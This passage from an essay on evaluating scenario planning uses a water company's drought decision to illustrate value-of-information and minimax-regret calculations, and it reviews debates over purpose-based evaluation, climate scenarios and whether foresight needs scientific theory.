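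A forecaster who calls this a success accepts that accurate probabilities are a means to good decisions. One who calls it a failure must either value accuracy for its own sake or expect the 60% estimate to lead to worse decisions later. The second reason is reasonable, but it also values accuracy for its effect on decisions.

### Better decisions as the common aim

According to the National Academies' *Lessons from Experience*, Peter Schwartz, the former Shell planner, holds that the test of a scenario is whether it improves action now, not whether it predicts correctly. In his example, an oil company asked in the 1980s whether there was a scenario in which the Cold War ended. His analysis found one, and the company changed its behaviour. Schwartz is describing his own work, and a change in behaviour is not always an improvement, but his test is clear enough to turn into a calculation.

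Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing the best choice somebody can make with it and the best choice they can make without it:

value = Σₘ P(m) × maxₐ E[u(a) | m] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here m is something the person might learn, and P(m) is the chance of learning it. An option is written a, and u(a) is how good its result is. E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures, "| m" means "after learning m", and max means that the person picks the best option. Σ sums over everything the person might learn.

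The water company is deciding whether to spend £1 million on a second emergency supply that guards against a £3 million loss. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the neighbouring company draws on the same river, in which case the present supply has an 80% chance of failing. Otherwise, the present supply is safe.

Without further information, the chance of failure is 20% (0.25 × 0.8) and the expected loss is £600,000, so the company doesn't buy. The flat two-page drought account prompts the manager to telephone and find out:

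| What the neighbour says | Chance | Best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We use the same river" | 25% | Buy the second supply | £1 million |
| "We use a different river" | 75% | Don't buy | £0 |

The average cost is now £250,000, so the account and the call together are worth £350,000. They would be worth nothing if the second supply cost £2.5 million, because even after learning about the shared river, the company would do better to accept an expected loss of £2.4 million than to buy it. The account and the call would also be worth nothing if the manager had been going to call anyway.

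This is a strong case for treating decisions as fundamental in the explanatory sense. It explains why Fewer Baths is useless, since no answer to any question it raises would change what the company does. It also explains why a dependency is valuable when somebody can act on it, why a signpost is worthless if it appears too late, and why consistency matters, since preparing for events that could not occur together wastes money.

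Even in this simple case, the 25% can't have been the manager's own estimate, because the manager had never thought about the neighbour's river. The formula assumes a complete list of options and possible discoveries, but many of the best scenarios add something to that list. Somebody else has to calculate their value, usually afterwards, and that person's list may be incomplete too.

### Where the calculation runs out

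Many scenario planners decline to give the probabilities that this calculation requires. It also requires values for the consequences, and Ram (2012) points out that planners may disagree about these under deep uncertainty.

Planners can instead look for a robust choice without using probabilities. One common method uses regret, which is the difference between an option's cost in a given future and the cost of the best option in that future. The planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The first two rows below repeat the water company's choice, and the last adds a future in which the second supply turns out to be polluted and costs another £2 million to clean up.

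| Future | Cost of buying | Cost of not buying | Regret if it buys | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present supply holds | £1 million | £0 | £1 million | £0 |
| Present supply fails | £1 million | £3 million | £0 | £2 million |
| Present supply holds, second is polluted | £3 million | £0 | £3 million | £0 |

With only the first two futures, the largest regret is £1 million for buying and £2 million for not buying, so the company should buy. If the group includes the polluted supply, the largest regret for buying rises to £3 million, so the company should not buy. The group has assigned no probabilities, but the answer depends on whether it thinks the polluted supply belongs on the list.

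Planners who count the futures in which a plan does acceptably well face the same problem, because the count depends on which futures they include. The European Environment Agency, for example, counts only "plausible" futures when it defines a robust strategy. Plausibility can therefore decide the result, though it looked like a low bar. A group that excludes the polluted supply has in effect given it a probability of zero, and one that includes it weights it equally with the other futures. Either choice is a rough judgment of likelihood, even if the planners wanted to avoid making one.

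Some fictions cause a different problem because they change what people want, and therefore change u, which the formula requires to be fixed. Suppose the district's councillors want the cheapest way through a drought and plan to ration water by price, at a cost of £4 million. They read The Evening Auction, decide that neighbours should not have to outbid one another for water, and choose equal rations at £6 million. Judged by the goals they had before reading, the fiction cost the district £2 million, but judged by their new goals, it saved them from a serious mistake.

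In urban planning, too, evaluators who look only at formal decisions can miss plans that shift people's preferences or how they understand a problem, as Goodspeed (2017) warns in *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning*. Officials may even stop citing a very successful plan because they take its ideas for granted.

One test of the new goals is whether the councillors would keep them after hearing the best case for pricing and seeing what equal rations would cost. Keeping them would be a reason to take the change seriously, but if the councillors changed their minds again, the fiction probably only stirred them up for an evening. This test doesn't give a figure in pounds, and somebody who thought pricing was fair from the start could still say the councillors had made a mistake.

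### Judging by purpose

If no single test covers every case, people could judge each scenario by its own purpose, as Baumer and colleagues recommend for design fiction. Urban planners have a similar rule. In a 1997 article quoted by Goodspeed, Baer argued that the right criteria for a plan are "implicit in the concept that the plan embodies".

Mastop and Faludi, also writing in 1997, applied the idea to two kinds of plan. A project plan is a blueprint, such as the drawings for a reservoir, and succeeds if the builders build what it shows. A strategic plan is a frame of reference for later choices, and succeeds if it plays a real part in them. Suppose the district's strategy is for the company to build a reservoir only after five dry winters, and the winters stay wet. An inspector who checked the plan against the landscape would find no reservoir and might record a failure, although the company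 had followed the strategy.

Judging a scenario by its purpose works well when it has only one, but many have several. In *Negotiating future climates for public policy* (2008), Hulme and Dessai say that climate scenarios can teach people, motivate them, or serve practical work such as engineering design. A scenario describing a frightening summer might motivate householders but be useless to an engineer choosing a pipe.

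Changes that make a scenario better for one purpose can make it worse for another. Lempert points out that adding detail to make a scenario more relevant also makes it less representative of the range of possible futures. Checking scenarios against evidence to make them more credible leaves less room for surprises. Facts can also lose their caveats as they pass from scientists to users, who then treat them as more certain than the scientists intended.

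Makers of national climate scenarios resolve these conflicts in different ways. In *The social and scientific values that shape national climate scenarios* (2017), Skelton, Porter and colleagues compared British, Dutch and Swiss scenarios using 37 documents and 15 interviews. They found three views of what good science for decision-making should put first: advancing the science, building networks and exchanging knowledge, or meeting users' needs.

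The British climate scenarios of 2009, the first in the world to include probabilities, used small grid squares so that users could look up their own area. But confidence was lowest at the local scale, which interested users most. The Swiss team left much of the Alps out of its 2011 scenarios because it doubted that it could interpret the models reliably there. That left little help for Alpine villages worried about floods, though an extension later covered the region. Both teams had to decide how much reliability to give up for relevance, and they could not have settled that from a general instruction to judge scenarios by their purpose.

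A deeper problem is that some purposes are not worth having. Suppose the water company wants to raise prices without complaints, so it commissions a scenario in which everyone who objected to higher prices ends up queuing at a standpipe. If complaints then fall by half, the scenario is excellent for the company's purpose, but most householders would rightly judge it differently.

Goodspeed describes an evaluation framework by Harries in which assessors have to say whether they are using the decision-maker's goals or the goals of the technique. That is good practice, but in this case the householders' goals also matter and fit neither category, and somebody still has to decide whose goals count.

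The definition of a scenario gives limited help in choosing between purposes. If people make scenarios to inform thought or decisions, a story written to frighten householders out of complaining is propaganda in the form of a scenario, and its makers can't defend it as a successful scenario. The definition also rules out lying to readers about the present for any purpose. But many honest purposes remain, and a council with money for one project still has to choose between them.

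### Whether the field needs a theory

Some researchers think the field has so many standards because it lacks good theory. Fergnani and Chermack (2021), in *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, argue that the field has failed to join the established social sciences because its norms and beliefs lead it to resist scientific theory about how foresight works in organisations. They give nine related reasons for this resistance and make recommendations to authors, journal editors and practitioners. Ten experts published comments on the paper, and Fergnani and Chermack replied.

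Shardul Phadnis, who had tested scenarios on freight experts, contributed a commentary called *Advancing scenario planning theory*. A theory would have to explain why those experts tended to think better of an investment after a scenario that favoured it. They may have learned a reason they had missed, or they may have found that future easier to picture. A plain list of reasons should change other experts' views as much as a story does if the first explanation is right, but less if the second is. Knowing which is right would help anyone deciding whether to pay for stories.

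Several commentators agreed that more rigour was needed but doubted that calling for it would be enough. Minkkinen (2021) welcomed the challenge and raised further questions in *Rigor and diversity in the futures field*. Ahti Salo stated his view in his title, *Developing the needed scientific theory will not be easy*.

Hodgkinson (2021), in *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method)*, agrees that theory would help, but argues that preaching its virtues won't persuade practitioners, because neighbouring fields such as applied psychology have similar divides between researchers and practitioners. Hodgkinson recalls giving a talk on psychological research to a foresight audience. One eminent participant's reaction shocked many of those present, and Hodgkinson had to repeat that the talk was not a criticism of practitioners' work. Hodgkinson would rather treat foresight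 as an engineering problem, in which researchers and practitioners design tools together and use theory to understand why some work better than others.

George Cairns was more hostile, to judge by the title of the "manifesto" *Resistance to hegemony in theorising scenario methods* (2021). The disagreement extended to what a theory is. *The reception of theory in futures and foresight* (2021) points out that Fergnani and Chermack rely on two articles from a well-known three-part exchange on that question and leave out the third, by DiMaggio.

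The forecaster Fildes says in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* that it is still unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories, and wants researchers to work out how scenario construction and forecasting fit together.

Fergnani and Chermack are right that the field needs tested explanations, because planners now choose between methods largely on experience and reputation. With a theory, the water company could learn which kind of scenario makes managers more flexible, and why. But the theory couldn't settle how much money the company should give up for flexibility, or whether the council should care more about cheap water or equal shares.

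### Facts and aims

One way to sort the disagreements is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they knew every effect a scenario would have. If so, their dispute is at least partly about aims. Otherwise, it is about facts.

Much of the argument over whether to give scenarios probabilities is about facts. Some planners fear that probabilities make managers consider fewer futures, and others fear that managers who aren't given any will make up worse ones themselves. A researcher could give probabilities to half of a group of managers and compare the futures and options each half considers. The effect may differ between the people who wrote a scenario and strangers who download it, and both sides could accept that without giving up any principle.

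Once people agree on what a better decision is, it is also mostly a question of fact whether scenarios that score well on a method like the one Curnin and colleagues designed lead to better decisions. Whether people learn more by making a scenario than by reading one is mostly a question of fact too.

Suppose the council can afford only one project. A computer analysis would save the district £1 million on average but change no one's opinions. A series of fictional water bills would save nothing, but would lead 300 residents who had never discussed rationing to spend an evening arguing about who should get less water. Lempert's followers and Dunne and Raby's could accept all these figures and still choose different projects, because they want the money to achieve different things.

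Plausibility involves both kinds of disagreement. The water company's planners may disagree about whether to include the polluted supply partly because they disagree about how likely pollution is, and a laboratory can test the water. They also disagree about how small a risk the company should pay to avoid, and the people who drink the water and pay the bills have as much right to decide that as the planners do.
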